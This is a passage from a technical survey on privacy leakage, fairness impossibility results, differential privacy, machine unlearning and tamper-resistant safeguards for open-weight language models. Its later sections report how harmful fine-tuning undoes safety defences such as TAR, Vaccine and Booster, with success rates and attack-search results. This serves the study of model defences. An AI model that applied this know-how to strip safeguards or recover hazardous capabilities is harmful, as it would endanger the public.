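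Stadler and colleagues then used gradient reversal to hide whichever attribute had leaked most. Leakage of that attribute fell, but leakage of another rose, and every representation still had at least one attribute whose leakage exceeded the representation's usefulness. The rise is an experimental finding. The theorem does not imply it, and would hold even if hiding one attribute left the leakage of all the others unchanged.

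The pattern also appeared with other layers, a larger network and hospital discharge records from Texas. On US census records, even with a method that maximises the adversary's entropy, leakage exceeded the representation's usefulness for two of the four tested attributes. A learner that checks only the attribute it censored would miss this leakage.

However, even when some leakage is unavoidable, useful representations can differ in how much they leak. *Seeing Less Is Not Seeing Safely* (2026) compares the data that robots might export for three tasks. In navigation, some representations were equally useful by the study's criteria but exposed substantially different private information. A learner can therefore often reduce leakage without making the representation less useful for the task.

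### Tasks and populations the learner did not foresee

*Impossibility results for fair representations* (Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues, 2021) proves that no useful representation can guarantee, for every population and task, that all classifiers built from it will be fair. Researchers have often hoped that a regulator could secure this guarantee by cleaning a dataset once.

Their result on populations concerns demographic parity (equal rates of positive predictions). Suppose Z records only whether a patient is frail. At one hospital, half the patients with HIV and half of those without it are frail, so an extractor can learn nothing about HIV from Z. At a second hospital, which specialises in advanced HIV, 80 percent of patients with HIV are frail, compared with 20 percent of other patients. An extractor's advantage there is 0.6 rather than 0, even though the encoder is the same.

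The proof uses an extreme population. If a classifier doesn't give everyone the same answer, someone in one group must get a yes and someone in the other a no. In a population split equally between people like these two, the gap between the groups' yes rates is 100 percentage points. So any representation that supports a non-constant classifier fails for some population.

This holds only if the population can change in any way. If the distribution of Z within each group shifts by at most 5 percentage points in total variation (the largest change in the probability of any event), the advantage can rise by at most 0.1. A hospital that can justify such a limit can still give a guarantee.

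Lechner and colleagues' result on tasks holds even when the population is fixed. It applies to any two different tasks, at least one of which has unequal base rates. No representation can allow perfect predictions for both tasks and ensure that every classifier built from it satisfies equalised odds (equal false positive and false negative rates across groups) for both.

A malicious user can apply a readmission classifier to the task of predicting who needs follow-up care, or the reverse. Suppose 80 percent of patients with HIV and 20 percent of the others are readmitted, while half of each group needs follow-up. To satisfy equalised odds for readmission, the follow-up classifier must be positive equally often in both groups among patients who are readmitted, and likewise among those who aren't. At these rates, it can do so only if follow-up is independent of readmission within each group.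 But then, among patients who need follow-up, the readmission classifier is positive for 80 percent of those with HIV and 20 percent of the others, which violates equalised odds for the follow-up task.

The theorem as stated has a trivial exception. If one task is the exact opposite of the other, such as predicting who will return and predicting who won't, a representation that contains only the answer satisfies all the conditions. The argument holds when all four combinations of the two labels occur in both groups.

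The theorem also assumes that the user is malicious. A company that wants only accuracy would use the perfect classifier for each task, and a perfect classifier satisfies equalised odds. The conflict comes from protecting against every possible classifier.

### When one task is still feasible

Li, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2023), in *Information-Theoretic Bounds on The Removal of Attribute-Specific Bias From Neural Networks*, reply that failing on some task doesn't make a particular task infeasible. They prove that

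I(Z; Y) ≤ I(Z; A) + H(Y|A).

If Z reveals nothing about A, its information about Y can't exceed H(Y|A), the uncertainty about Y that remains once A is known. When A determines Y, H(Y|A) is zero, so Z can't carry any information about Y. In the readmission example with groups of equal size, H(Y|A) is 0.72 bits, so the bound allows a useful representation.

If the files determine who will return, such a representation exists. The hospital can mark 20 percent of each group as "will return", another 20 percent as "won't return", and everyone else as "unclear". The first two marks are always correct, and none of the three reveals HIV status. Z then contains 0.4 bits about readmission, the most possible without leakage, so the bound of 0.72 bits is correct but loose.

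Li and colleagues also tested six methods for removing information about sex from a classifier of blond hair. When all the blond people in the training photographs were women and all the others were men, no method reduced the estimated information about sex by more than 3.5 percent. The methods began to work once the researchers included enough counterexamples.

The reply is right about a known task and population, and Lechner and colleagues agree that demographic parity is possible when the learner knows the population. But the reply doesn't answer their point about shifts, because I(Z; A) and H(Y|A) both describe a single population. Lechner and colleagues also call the whole effort to build fair representations basically futile, but their theorems only rule out a universal guarantee.

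A weaker guarantee for unknown tasks may still be possible. *Fair Representation* (2021) shows that a representation can fully satisfy seven fairness standards if they don't conflict, and approximately satisfy them if they do. The approximation trades off the representation's fairness against how well it distinguishes people.

### A harmless fact that exposes a secret

In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that access to a database should reveal nothing about a person that couldn't be learned without that access. *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases* (Dwork and Naor, 2010) proves that no useful release can meet this standard against every extractor with outside knowledge.

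They illustrate the problem with a database that gives the average height of women by nationality. Suppose an extractor has heard that the radio host Terry Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. That fact reveals little about her height by itself, but together with the database it reveals her exact height, even if she isn't in the database.

The general proof works for secrets unrelated to the published statistics. Suppose the hospital publishes how many patients returned this year, and an extractor has been told, "This man has HIV if the number is odd, and doesn't if it is even." The tip works like an encrypted message whose key is the published number. It is useless before publication, because the number is about equally likely to be odd or even, but once the number is published, the extractor can work out the man's HIV status.

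Dwork and Naor assume the following:

- The release teaches its users something that they couldn't have predicted. In the simpler version of the theorem, its min-entropy (−log₂ of the chance of guessing it blind) must be at least three times the length of the secret in bits, plus a margin.
- The data almost always contain a secret of that length.
- The release alone rarely allows anyone to find the secret.

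Some side information is then almost useless alone but lets someone with the release find the secret almost every time. Adding noise to the release doesn't necessarily prevent this. Noise could turn an even count into an odd one, but Dwork and Naor extend the proof to approximate releases by using error-correcting codes to make the side information tolerate errors.

The theorem shows only that such a tip exists, and Dwork and Naor call the extractor who has it "arguably contrived". In their construction, whoever writes the tip knows the secret and could reveal it instead. The height example is more natural, because someone could notice that one woman is shorter than another without knowing either height. The theorem rules out an absolute promise, because a learner can't inspect everything that other people know, but it doesn't show how often extractors have useful tips.

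Encryption can meet a standard much like Dalenius's because the intended recipient has a key and the eavesdropper doesn't. A public database has no such separation, since the user it is meant to inform may also be the extractor.

### Bounding what a record adds

Differential privacy replaces the absolute guarantee with a relative one. It allows a release to reveal harmful facts but limits how much any one person's record can change what the release is likely to contain. Terry Gross's height would leak in the same way if her record were left out of the data, so the leak doesn't violate differential privacy.

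Suppose an insurer consults a database with ε = 0.1 before deciding whether to cover someone, and would have a 10 percent chance of refusing if that person's record were missing. With the record included, the chance is at most about 11 percent. This holds whatever the insurer already knows, because the guarantee limits how much the release can differ with and without the record. The insurer might still refuse coverage because of what the database reveals about similar people, but withholding the record would have made little difference.

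The guarantee is weaker when other people's records reveal the same fact. *Rethinking Disclosure Prevention with Pointwise Maximal Leakage* (Saeidian, Cervia and colleagues, 2023) discusses an earlier example in which one patient's data perfectly match those of many others. Removing that patient's record changes the output very little, but the output can still reveal what the record contained.

Saeidian and colleagues argue that it is possible to limit what an extractor learns, not only what a record adds. They divide facts by how predictable they are. A large population's average is a global feature, because someone who knew the true distribution could predict it almost exactly. One person's row in the database is a local feature, because even someone who knew the distribution couldn't predict it. They propose releasing global features and protecting local ones.

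The guarantee uses pointwise maximal leakage, which limits how much any single output can improve an extractor's chance of guessing any attribute. If the limit is a factor of 10 and the best guess without the output is right less than one time in ten, no output can make that attribute certain. This also holds for extractors with mistaken beliefs, as long as they consider the same inputs possible, because an output makes an attribute certain by ruling out every other value, and what it rules out doesn't depend on how likely the extractor thinks each input is.

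This protects only against certainty. An extractor whose confidence rises from 9 to 90 percent has learned a great deal, but the definition doesn't count that as disclosure. A limit of 10 also doesn't protect HIV status, since a blind guess at a yes-or-no attribute is right at least half the time.

The proposal doesn't contradict Dwork and Naor, because it defines usefulness and breach differently. Dwork and Naor require the release to contain something its users couldn't predict, while Saeidian and colleagues judge predictability by the true distribution. Under their definition, an accurate average that reveals Terry Gross's height isn't a breach, because someone who knew the distribution could have inferred her height from the tip alone. An extractor who didn't know the distribution would still learn her height by combining the tip with the release. Whether that is acceptable depends on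 what the learner wants to prevent.

### Harmless answers that combine

A language model's provider faces all these problems at once. It doesn't know what a user will try to infer or what the user already knows, and the user can ask more than one question. A filter that checks each answer separately can let through answers that together reveal something the provider meant to withhold.

The earlier pair of random numbers, whose product is +1 exactly when the patient has HIV, shows how this can happen. If one answer reveals the first number and another reveals the second, the two together reveal the patient's HIV status, although each alone reveals nothing about it. Similarly, Lechner and colleagues prove that two sets of features can each be perfectly fair but allow complete unfairness when a user has both.

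Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, compare the problem to early attempts at anonymising data. Removing names from records didn't protect people, because combinations of other details could identify them. They measure leakage by how much the answers raise a user's confidence in conclusions the provider wants to withhold. If each answer leaks at most ε on average, k answers leak at most

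kε + Σ_{j=2}^{k} I(answer j; earlier answers | the user's target).

The sum measures how much the answers depend on one another once the target is fixed. If the answers are independent given the target, the sum is zero and the total leakage is at most kε. In the example with two numbers, ε is zero, but anyone who knows the patient's HIV status can work out one answer from the other. The sum is therefore 1 bit, which equals the total leakage. The bound covers questions fixed in advance, not questions that a user chooses after seeing earlier answers.

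One defence is to return a blank at random. Suppose a single answer could leak up to 0.5 bits, and the provider wants to limit 100 independent answers to 0.5 bits in total. Each answer can then leak only 0.005 bits on average, so the provider can give a real answer just 1 percent of the time. Honest users lose 99 percent of the model's usefulness wherever the provider applies this rule. More selective defences may do better, but Glukhov and colleagues prove that even then an honest user can learn at most ε, plus the part of their question that the withheld answer wouldn't settle, plus a term for confidence gained in permitted conclusions. Apart from the last term, this bound has the same form as the one from Li and colleagues, with the withheld answer in place of the sensitive attribute. Honest users lose the most when they need the same knowledge as the extractor.

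Like differential privacy, this approach measures what a system adds. But a differential privacy guarantee holds whatever the extractor knows, whereas this one requires the provider to specify the range of beliefs that users might start with. A provider can't do this for a subject as broad as chemistry. The provider also has to enforce the limit of k questions, even though one person may use several accounts or combine answers from different companies. If the provider publishes the weights, it can't limit the number of questions at all.

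In *No More, No Less*, Rauba, Seputis and colleagues (2026) try to apply least privilege to language models by restricting the computation available for each request. They replace selected weight matrices with products of smaller ones, and the provider chooses how much of each product to use. In a model with half a billion parameters, they reduced performance in chemistry while largely preserving it in other subjects. They warn that users may recover suppressed capabilities through adaptive prompting or further training.

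The theorem from Stadler and colleagues doesn't directly limit this method, because it concerns what a representation reveals about a user's input, not what a model can do. The problem of combined answers does apply, because restricting each request doesn't stop a user from combining the results of many requests, even if each legitimately needed the part of the model it used.

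## Unlearning and tamper resistance as two-level games

Once a hospital publishes a model's weights, it can't control what anyone does with them, so it has to prepare for the extractor's response in advance. It can do this if it knows how a small change to the model would change that response. The learner's training problem then contains the extractor's problem as a constraint, as in Shokri's location game. A linear program solved that game exactly, but for a neural network the learner usually has to follow gradients.

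### An auditor inside the training loop

Suppose some patients withdraw their consent, and the hospital wants its model to forget their records without retraining from scratch. *Adversarial Machine Unlearning* (Di, Yu and colleagues, 2024) models this as a Stackelberg game. The learner adjusts the weights θ, and an auditor then uses membership inference on the model's outputs to try to tell the forgotten records from records never used in training.

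The auditor trains a classifier a on some of these outputs, D_tr(θ), and measures its success M on the others, D_val(θ). The learner solves

min_θ L(θ) + αM(D_val(θ); a*) subject to a* ∈ argmax_a M(D_tr(θ); a),

where L is the model's loss on the records it should keep and α is the weight on the auditor's success.

A change in θ affects M in two ways. It changes the outputs that the auditor has to classify, which ordinary training software can handle. It also changes the classifier that the auditor learns, and there is usually no formula for a* in terms of θ. The implicit function theorem gives the derivative anyway. At the auditor's optimum, some set of equations F(θ, a*) = 0 holds, for example that the slope of its objective is zero. If θ changes slightly, a* has to change by just enough to keep the equations true, so

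da*/dθ = −(∂F/∂a)⁻¹ ∂F/∂θ.

(The 2024 preprint prints this formula with the two partial derivatives swapped.)

For example, let θ be a single number, the gap between the model's average outputs on forgotten and unseen records. The auditor picks a weight a to maximise aθ − a²/2 − a⁴/4, where the last two terms penalise large weights. At the optimum θ − a − a³ = 0, so da/dθ = 1/(1 + 3a²). When θ is 2, a is 1 and the derivative is 1/4. Reducing θ to 1.9 should therefore lower a to about 0.975, which matches the exact solution to three decimal places. The learner can use the derivative to estimate this change without solving the auditor's problem again.

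This indirect effect matters only because the auditor trains on one set of outputs and is scored on another. If the two sets and the two objectives were the same, a* would already maximise M, and a small change in a* would not change M to first order. This is Danskin's theorem, which Hamm's filter relies on. The gradient formula in Di and colleagues' paper includes only the indirect effect, but software that differentiates the whole calculation would normally include the direct effect as well.

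Their algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Take a training step that lowers the loss on the retained records.
2. Run forgotten and unseen records through the model to build the auditor's data.
3. Solve the auditor's problem.
4. Differentiate through the solution and take a step that lowers the auditor's success.

The auditor is a linear support vector machine. Its training problem is convex, so step 3 finds a true best response within that class. The learner's problem is NP-hard in general, and the algorithm only approximates its solution. Differentiating through the auditor's solution takes time that grows with the cube of the size of the auditor's problem.

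Di and colleagues tested the method on three collections of small images: CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which have 10 and 100 classes, and SVHN, which contains house numbers. The model had to forget a random 10 percent of its training images, or 5 percent for SVHN. They compared it with a model retrained without those images. The table shows some of the results for CIFAR-10, with accuracies in percent.

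| Method | Accuracy on test images | Accuracy on forgotten images | Auditor's accuracy | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining from scratch | 92.9 | 92.3 | 50.7 | 14.9 |
| More training on retained images | 91.1 | 98.5 | 54.1 | 0.5 |
| Random labels for forgotten images | 92.2 | 98.1 | 52.2 | 0.8 |
| Stackelberg game | 89.4 | 93.5 | 52.0 | 1.5 |

The game made the model respond to forgotten images much more as it does to unseen ones, though test accuracy was 3.5 points lower than with retraining. But the auditor's accuracy was only slightly lower than with the random-label method, by less than the variation between runs. The results were better on SVHN, where the auditor's accuracy was 50.1 percent, test accuracy was within half a point of the retrained model's, and unlearning took 3 minutes instead of 20.

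When the model had to forget a whole class of CIFAR-10 images, the auditor was right more than 98 percent of the time against every method, including retraining. The retrained model had never seen those images, so it had no memory of them for the auditor to detect. The auditor succeeded because it was comparing images of one class with images of the others, and the model's outputs naturally differ between classes. Reducing the auditor's accuracy to chance here would make the model less like a retrained one.

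The experiments support a claim only about linear auditors that read the model's outputs. Di and colleagues avoided neural-network auditors because they could make unlearning slower than retraining, which would defeat its purpose. A fresh extractor of another kind might therefore do better, as one did against the adversarially trained encoders.

### Two levels without an opponent

An unlearning problem can also have two levels but only one player. Most unlearning methods for language models minimise f(θ) + λr(θ), where f is low when the model has forgotten the target material and r is its loss on material it should keep. Reisizadeh, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *BLUR*, argue that forgetting should take priority. They propose

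min_θ r(θ) subject to θ ∈ argmin f.

The learner finds all the models that forget as well as possible and picks the most useful one. No extractor responds at either level.

Their illustration uses r = (θ − 2)² and f = |θ − 1| + |θ + 1|. Every θ from −1 to 1 minimises f, and of these, θ = 1 minimises r. The weighted sum also gives exactly 1 whenever λ is at least 1, although they present this as a case where it gives a different answer. A smoother f shows the difference better. If f is zero between −1 and 1 and equals the squared distance from that interval elsewhere, the weighted sum gives θ = 1 + 1/(1 + λ), which is above 1 for every finite λ.

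BLUR, their algorithm, moves the weights a small distance against the direction

u = γ∇f + ∇r − (⟨∇f, ∇r⟩/‖∇f‖²)∇f.

The last term removes the part of the retain gradient that lies along the forget gradient, so protecting useful knowledge doesn't undo the forgetting, to first order. If ∇f = (1, 0) and ∇r = (−2, 1), their sum is (−1, 1), and a step in the opposite direction worsens forgetting. With γ = 1, BLUR steps against (1, 1) instead, which improves forgetting but makes the retain loss worse. Reisizadeh and colleagues prove that, for suitably smooth and bounded losses, the forget gradient shrinks towards zero on average. Training may therefore stop at a point that isn't optimal for forgetting.

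On WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, BLUR lowered a model's accuracy on biology from 63.7 to 26.9 percent, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing. Accuracy on general questions fell only from 58.1 to 57.0 percent. RMU, an established method with the same two losses, left biology accuracy at 31.2 percent.

On a benchmark of news articles, BLUR lowered the model's score for knowledge of the forgotten articles to 29.0, compared with 43.9 for NPO, a standard method, and kept more of the other knowledge. But a measure of whether the model reveals which articles it was trained on, which should be zero, was 109.5 for BLUR and 109.4 for NPO. The paper says BLUR beats the alternatives on every unlearning measure, but its list of those measures omits this one. BLUR's objective doesn't represent an auditor, so there was no reason to expect this measure to improve.

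### Knowledge that shares structure

In Reisizadeh and colleagues' tests of NPO, the forget and retain gradients mostly pointed in conflicting directions. If they were exactly opposite, the retain gradient would have no orthogonal part for BLUR to use, and the model would lose useful knowledge at each step. This could happen if a model uses the same internal structure for the knowledge it should forget and the knowledge it should keep.

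Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, tested whether such sharing makes unlearning do more damage to other knowledge. They trained six language models, each with 254 million parameters, on the same Wikipedia articles, and varied the fraction of training steps, from none to all, in which they restricted how the model learned biology. In the restricted steps, biology articles could update only a small set of parameters in each layer, and the model had to process some of the other articles with those parameters switched off. Three measures of the models' internal representations confirmed that biology was more separate from the other subjects when the fraction was higher.

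They then applied three unlearning methods to every model and compared how much other knowledge was damaged at the same level of forgetting. For two methods, the damage was about four times smaller in the most separated models than in the ordinary one. For the third, it was only 1.3 times smaller, and the error ranges overlapped. The damage was greater in medicine, chemistry and earth science, which are close to biology, than in more distant subjects.

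This is better evidence than comparisons between easy and hard topics because the experiment holds the data and the unlearning methods fixed. But Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that the special training may have changed other properties of the models. They also did not test whether the separated models were harder to retrain.

The way training text presents facts also affects unlearning. Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, trained models on 862 facts about invented people and then tried to remove 100 of those facts. On their scale, a score of 0.5 meant the model lost the targeted facts and the facts it was meant to keep at the same rate, and higher scores meant more selective forgetting.

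When each passage of training text combined all the facts about one person, most scores were close to 0.5. Removing everything about selected people, instead of individual facts, raised the scores by 0.02 to 0.13. Writing each fact as a separate sentence raised them by 0.09 to 0.14, even though the sentences still appeared together in one passage. Training on several paraphrases of each fact also helped, matching or beating a single description in 44 of 48 comparisons.

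A hospital could use these results by keeping family details and medical history in separate sentences of its training text, but it would have to guess in advance which facts people might later ask it to remove. The tests measured only whether the model revealed a fact when prompted, so they don't show whether retraining would restore it.

### When the follower retrains the weights

An extractor with the weights can respond by training the model further. Let A_K(θ) be the model after K steps of training on the extractor's data. A learner who expects this can minimise

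L_align(θ) + λR(A_K(θ)),

where L_align is the loss of the released model, covering both safety and general ability, and R measures whatever the learner wants to avoid in the retrained model.

Implicit differentiation doesn't fit this game well, because an extractor can stop training long before it reaches an optimum. The learner can instead simulate the training and differentiate through its steps. After one step of size η that lowers the loss h on harmful answers, the weights are θ′ = θ − η∇h(θ). The gradient of R(θ′) with respect to the original weights is then

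(I − ηH)∇R(θ′),

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of h at θ. Every further step adds another factor of the same kind, so exact gradients for a long simulation are expensive. A common shortcut leaves out these factors and uses ∇R(θ′) alone.

Zloczower and colleagues describe several defences built on this idea. MLAC, published in 2023, trains a model against a simulated adversary that learns to adapt the model, and tries to keep the harmful loss high throughout the adversary's training. TAR samples attacks that retrain all the weights, and applies a penalty at points during each attack. For dangerous knowledge, the penalty favours outputs that spread probability evenly over many possible words, and for harmful requests it favours refusals. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), which introduced TAR, computes this penalty on data that the simulated attacks did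 not train on, so a model can't score well just by resisting attacks on particular examples.

AntiDote replaces the simulated training with a second network, the adversary, that generates the weight changes directly. The adversary takes the model's internal activations as input and produces low-rank patches, which are changes to weight matrices that relatively few numbers can describe. AntiDote trains the model to favour safe answers with the patches applied and to perform ordinary tasks without them. The adversary can respond quickly to each new version of the model, but only with patches it has learned to produce.

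Other designs allow harmful retraining but try to make it ruin the model. CTRAP simulates one harmful training step and teaches the resulting model to answer ordinary dialogue with a fixed error word. SDD teaches the model to answer harmful prompts with fluent but irrelevant text, in the hope that undoing this behavior will damage the model's ability to follow instructions.

SEAM makes the gradients of the harmful loss h and the ordinary loss c point in opposing directions. A small step of size η down the gradient of h changes c by about −η⟨∇c, ∇h⟩, which is positive when the gradients conflict, so ordinary performance gets worse. This kind of conflict also makes unlearning damage ordinary performance, but here the learner creates it deliberately so that the extractor suffers the damage. The calculation holds only near the released weights and for an extractor that follows the harmful gradient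 alone.

### Four templates and the extractors they assume

Zloczower and colleagues reviewed 15 defences and found that their training objectives follow four templates. In the table, L_c is the loss on ordinary tasks and L_h is the loss on harmful answers.

| Template | Objective | Extractor the learner plans for | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust region | max_{δ∈Δ} L_align(θ + δ) + λL_c(θ) | One whose changes δ stay within a set Δ | Vaccine, VAA |
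| Information removal | L_align(θ) − βL_h(θ) + αR_purge(θ) | One that relies on internal features present when the defence was trained | RepNoise |
| Look-ahead | L_align(θ) + λR(θ′), where θ′ is the model after a simulated attack | One that resembles a short simulated attack | MLAC, TAR, Booster, CTRAP |
| Coupling | L_align(θ) + L_couple(θ) | One whose harmful training still damages ordinary ability | SEAM, SDD |

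In the robust-region template, the sets of changes can apply to weights or to internal activations. Vaccine uses small changes to activations, while VAA changes weights and emphasises examples whose safe answers are easily lost. R_purge pushes the activations for harmful inputs towards something uninformative, such as random noise. L_couple ties progress on harmful answers to worse performance on ordinary tasks. The boundaries between the templates aren't sharp. For example, the paper's table puts AntiDote in the robust-region group, but its text describes it as a look-ahead defence.

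An extractor that trains for long enough can go beyond the conditions that any of these objectives covers. Suppose a defence makes the harmful loss almost flat around the released weights, with a slope of 0.1 until one weight has moved by 1 and a slope of 1 after that. With a step size of 0.1, the weight moves by 0.01 per step at first. If the learner simulates 50 steps, the harmful loss falls by only 0.05 in the simulation. An extractor reaches the steeper region after 100 steps, and the loss then falls by 1 over the next ten.

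The example shows how a defence can work during a short simulation and fail later. It doesn't prove that every defence must fail this way, because the templates don't determine what happens outside the conditions the learner trained for. Experiments are needed to find out whether protection lasts there.

### Seventy-two defended runs

The six defences that Zloczower and colleagues tested covered every template except information removal. Vaccine, VAA and a sharpness-aware unlearning method came from the robust-region group, Booster and CTRAP from the look-ahead group, and SDD from the coupling group. The four models each had 7 or 8 billion parameters. Harmfulness was the average score on StrongREJECT, an automated judge that rates each answer from 0 to 1 by how useful it would be for a harmful request.

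Harmfulness rose in all 72 defended runs, by between 0.022 and 0.520, with an average of 0.372. In most runs, the rise came during the first pass through the data and took about as much training as in the undefended model, so many of the defences didn't delay the attack by much.

The defences made almost no difference to Llama-3.1's final score at the highest of the three learning rates. The six defended models scored between 0.515 and 0.527, compared with 0.528 for the undefended one. At the same learning rate, the extractor restored harmful behaviour in Llama-2 with Vaccine, raising its score from 0.013 to 0.393, and also made the model more capable, raising its accuracy on ordinary questions from 45.1 to 53.7 percent.

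VAA on a model called Zephyr was the exception, as harmfulness never exceeded 0.069 at any learning rate. But the defence had reduced the model's accuracy on ordinary questions from 66.4 to 42.5 percent before the attack, and further training at the highest rate lowered it to 37.8 percent. On another model, Qwen3, VAA held final harmfulness to 0.241 at that rate, while accuracy fell from 45.5 to 25.5 percent. An extractor who needs a capable model would consider that result at least a partial failure.

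The headline result makes success easy for the extractor, since it counts a run with a rise of only 0.022 the same as one with a rise of 0.520. The close match between many defended models and the undefended ones is stronger evidence. Each combination of model, defence and learning rate had only one run, so small differences may be due to chance. Zloczower and colleagues also had to adapt the sharpness-aware method to a different task from the one its developers intended. They can't say whether VAA would have held on Zephyr if training had continued beyond their longest attack.

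These experiments mostly concern whether a model is willing to answer harmful requests. The undefended models had learned to refuse them but still had knowledge that retraining could make them use. Filtering dangerous material from the original training data would leave an extractor less to recover.

### A search over attacks

Running one attack for longer tests only one of the extractor's options. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models, including five defended versions of Llama-3-8B, against nine kinds of tampering. Some changed the weights, one changed internal representations while the model was running, and two used only harmless training data. For each pair of model and attack, an automated search tried 40 configurations and kept the most harmful result among those that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by no more than 10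 percent.

The limit on lost ability matters because an extractor can easily produce a model that complies with every request but has lost much of its general ability. Without the limit, the configuration with the highest harmfulness score cut one model's accuracy on the general test from 59 to 18 percent. The search also gives only a lower bound on the damage from the extractor's best response, since a configuration outside the 40 tried might do more.

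All 21 models had a worst-case StrongREJECT score above 0.74. Even harmless training data made the models more harmful, so a company that adapts a published model for ordinary work can unintentionally weaken its safeguards. In smaller tests, models with 32 and 70 billion parameters were about as easy to tamper with as the 8-billion-parameter ones.

Of the five defended models, TAR reduced the worst case the most, by 0.12 from the undefended model's 0.88. But its accuracy on the general test was about 18 percent before any attack, compared with 45 percent for the undefended model. Eight percentage points of that loss came from failing to give answers in the requested format, and the rest from wrong answers.

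Hossain and colleagues also rebuilt seven defences and applied each to three models. On two of the models, four of the defences left average harmfulness after malicious attacks within 0.04 of the undefended level. Two others, CTRL and T-Vaccine, reduced the Llama models' general accuracy to between 7 and 9 percent, but average harmfulness after attack was still at least 0.70. TAR lowered average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

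Some defences did better against a weaker extractor that had a small training budget and mostly harmless data. After Hossain and colleagues tuned Booster against this attack, harmfulness was 0.07 on Qwen3-8B and 0.41 on a Llama model, compared with 0.56 on each without a defence. Similar tuning of a version of TAR gave 0.22 instead of 0.39. Against the full-strength attack, harmfulness still ended at 0.82 or higher for all the tuned defences.

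This partial resistance could be useful to a company that lets customers retrain a model on the company's computers, because the company can limit how much training they do and check their data. The publisher of an open model can't do either.

### Stronger simulated extractors

If short simulations produce weak defences, the learner can simulate a stronger extractor. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) introduces a method called PATCHER that makes this affordable. It simulates hundreds of steps of harmful training and records the total change in the weights, δ. It then trains the model on safe answers with the loss

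αL(θ + δ) + (1 − α)L(θ),

so that the model learns to answer safely both with and without the change. The same δ serves for up to 1,000 training steps before PATCHER runs a new simulation. TAR, by contrast, simulates a new attack for every step of its defence. Training with PATCHER took 2.25 times as long as ordinary safety training, or 1.55 times as long when the simulation and the defence ran in parallel.

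The paper supports this design with a bound on the learner's gradient error. Suppose the simulated extractor takes T_train steps and the real one takes T_test, which is at least as many, with the same data and step size η. The error, relative to the size of the correct gradient, is at most

η[M₋T_test + M₊G(T_test − T_train)]

plus smaller terms. M₋ and M₊ limit how quickly the gradients of the harmful and safe losses change, and G limits how large the harmful gradient can be relative to the safe one. The first term comes from the shortcut of ignoring second derivatives, and the other from simulating too short an attack. Reusing δ adds only a term proportional to η².

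If M₋, M₊ and G are all 1 and η is 0.001, a learner that simulates 100 steps of a 400-step attack has an error of up to about 0.7. Simulating all 400 steps lowers this to 0.4. When the error is below 1, a small enough training step is sure to help. But the bound's first term grows with the length of the real attack, so for a 1,000-step attack the bound no longer guarantees that a training step helps, even if the learner simulates all 1,000 steps.

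The main experiments used a 1.5-billion-parameter model, 300 simulated steps and real attacks of 2,000 steps. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests from one standard set that the retrained model complied with. The columns differ in where the extractor's harmful training data came from.

| Defence | Same source as the simulation | Second source | Third source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 56.0 | 70.4 | 76.1 |
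| Vaccine | 72.6 | 78.5 | 84.5 |
| Booster | 57.4 | 68.2 | 77.7 |
| TAR | 91.2 | 92.1 | 97.0 |
| PATCHER | 18.2 | 37.1 | 71.4 |

PATCHER had the lowest rate in every column, but it lost most of its benefit with data from the third source and became less effective as the extractor's dataset grew. Lengthening the simulation from 50 to 300 steps strengthened the defence considerably, and further increases helped less. One explanation in the paper is that a longer simulation helps less when the real extractor trains on different data and moves the weights in a different direction.

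These comparisons depend heavily on the set-up. TAR did worse here than ordinary safety training, whereas in TamperBench it was one of the few defences with any effect on full-strength attacks. A new defence may therefore look better than its rivals partly because its developers tuned it more carefully. PATCHER also resisted attacks of other lengths in its developers' tests, but neither TamperBench nor the 72-run study included it.

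## Raising the extractor's cost instead of removing knowledge

An extractor with its own textbooks can teach a published model even a subject the model never learned. The learner can only affect how much money, time, data and skill this takes, so that effort is the quantity to bound.

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) accept this more modest aim in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. They write that enough retraining on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a practical defence can at most make harmful retraining "sufficiently onerous". How onerous it must be depends on what the extractor stands to gain and what alternatives it has.

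### A deterrence game

Let c(θ) be the lowest cost at which an extractor can get a capability from the published model θ, and let c₀ be the lowest cost by any other route, such as a different open model. Economists call the other route an outside option. An extractor that values the capability at V acts only if

V > min(c(θ), c₀).

The learner tries to minimise the usefulness it gives up plus the harm done by the extractors that act.

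The following numbers are only illustrative. Four potential extractors value the capability at $300, $2,000, $10,000 and $50,000. The table shows how many of them act.

| Cost through the hospital's model | No other route | Another model offers the capability for $5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | 3 | 3 |
| $4,000 | 2 | 2 |
| $20,000 | 1 | 2, both through the other model |

Each improvement in the defence deters one more extractor if extractors have no other route. If they can use another model, raising the cost from $4,000 to $20,000 deters nobody, because the two remaining extractors switch to it. Their switching may matter to the hospital legally, but it doesn't reduce the harm. Once the hospital's model costs more than $5,000 to misuse, the hospital has no reason to make it any less useful.

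The outside option also makes each developer's best response depend on what the others do. Suppose two developers have equally capable models that cost $500 to misuse, and each can raise that cost to $20,000. If only one does so, all the extractors use the other model. If both do, they deter the extractors with prizes of $2,000 and $10,000. When each developer cares about total harm and thinks deterring these extractors is worth the money spent on defence, the game has two pure-strategy Nash equilibria, one in which both defend their models and one in which neither does.

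OpenAI used similar reasoning when it released its open model gpt-oss. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, retrained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed an extractor with millions of dollars of computing power but without the means to build such a model from scratch. On most of the biology tests, some existing open model already scored at or near the level gpt-oss had reached before this retraining. They concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to what extractors could do in biology, and this finding contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it.

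The rival models did not get the same retraining, so the outside option was probably better than the comparison suggests, and the added risk smaller. But comparing each release with the one before it can hide a cumulative effect. If ten developers in turn each cut the extractor's cost by 20 percent, each release looks like a small change, but the total reduction is almost 90 percent. No developer can reverse its own contribution, because copies of a published model stay in circulation.

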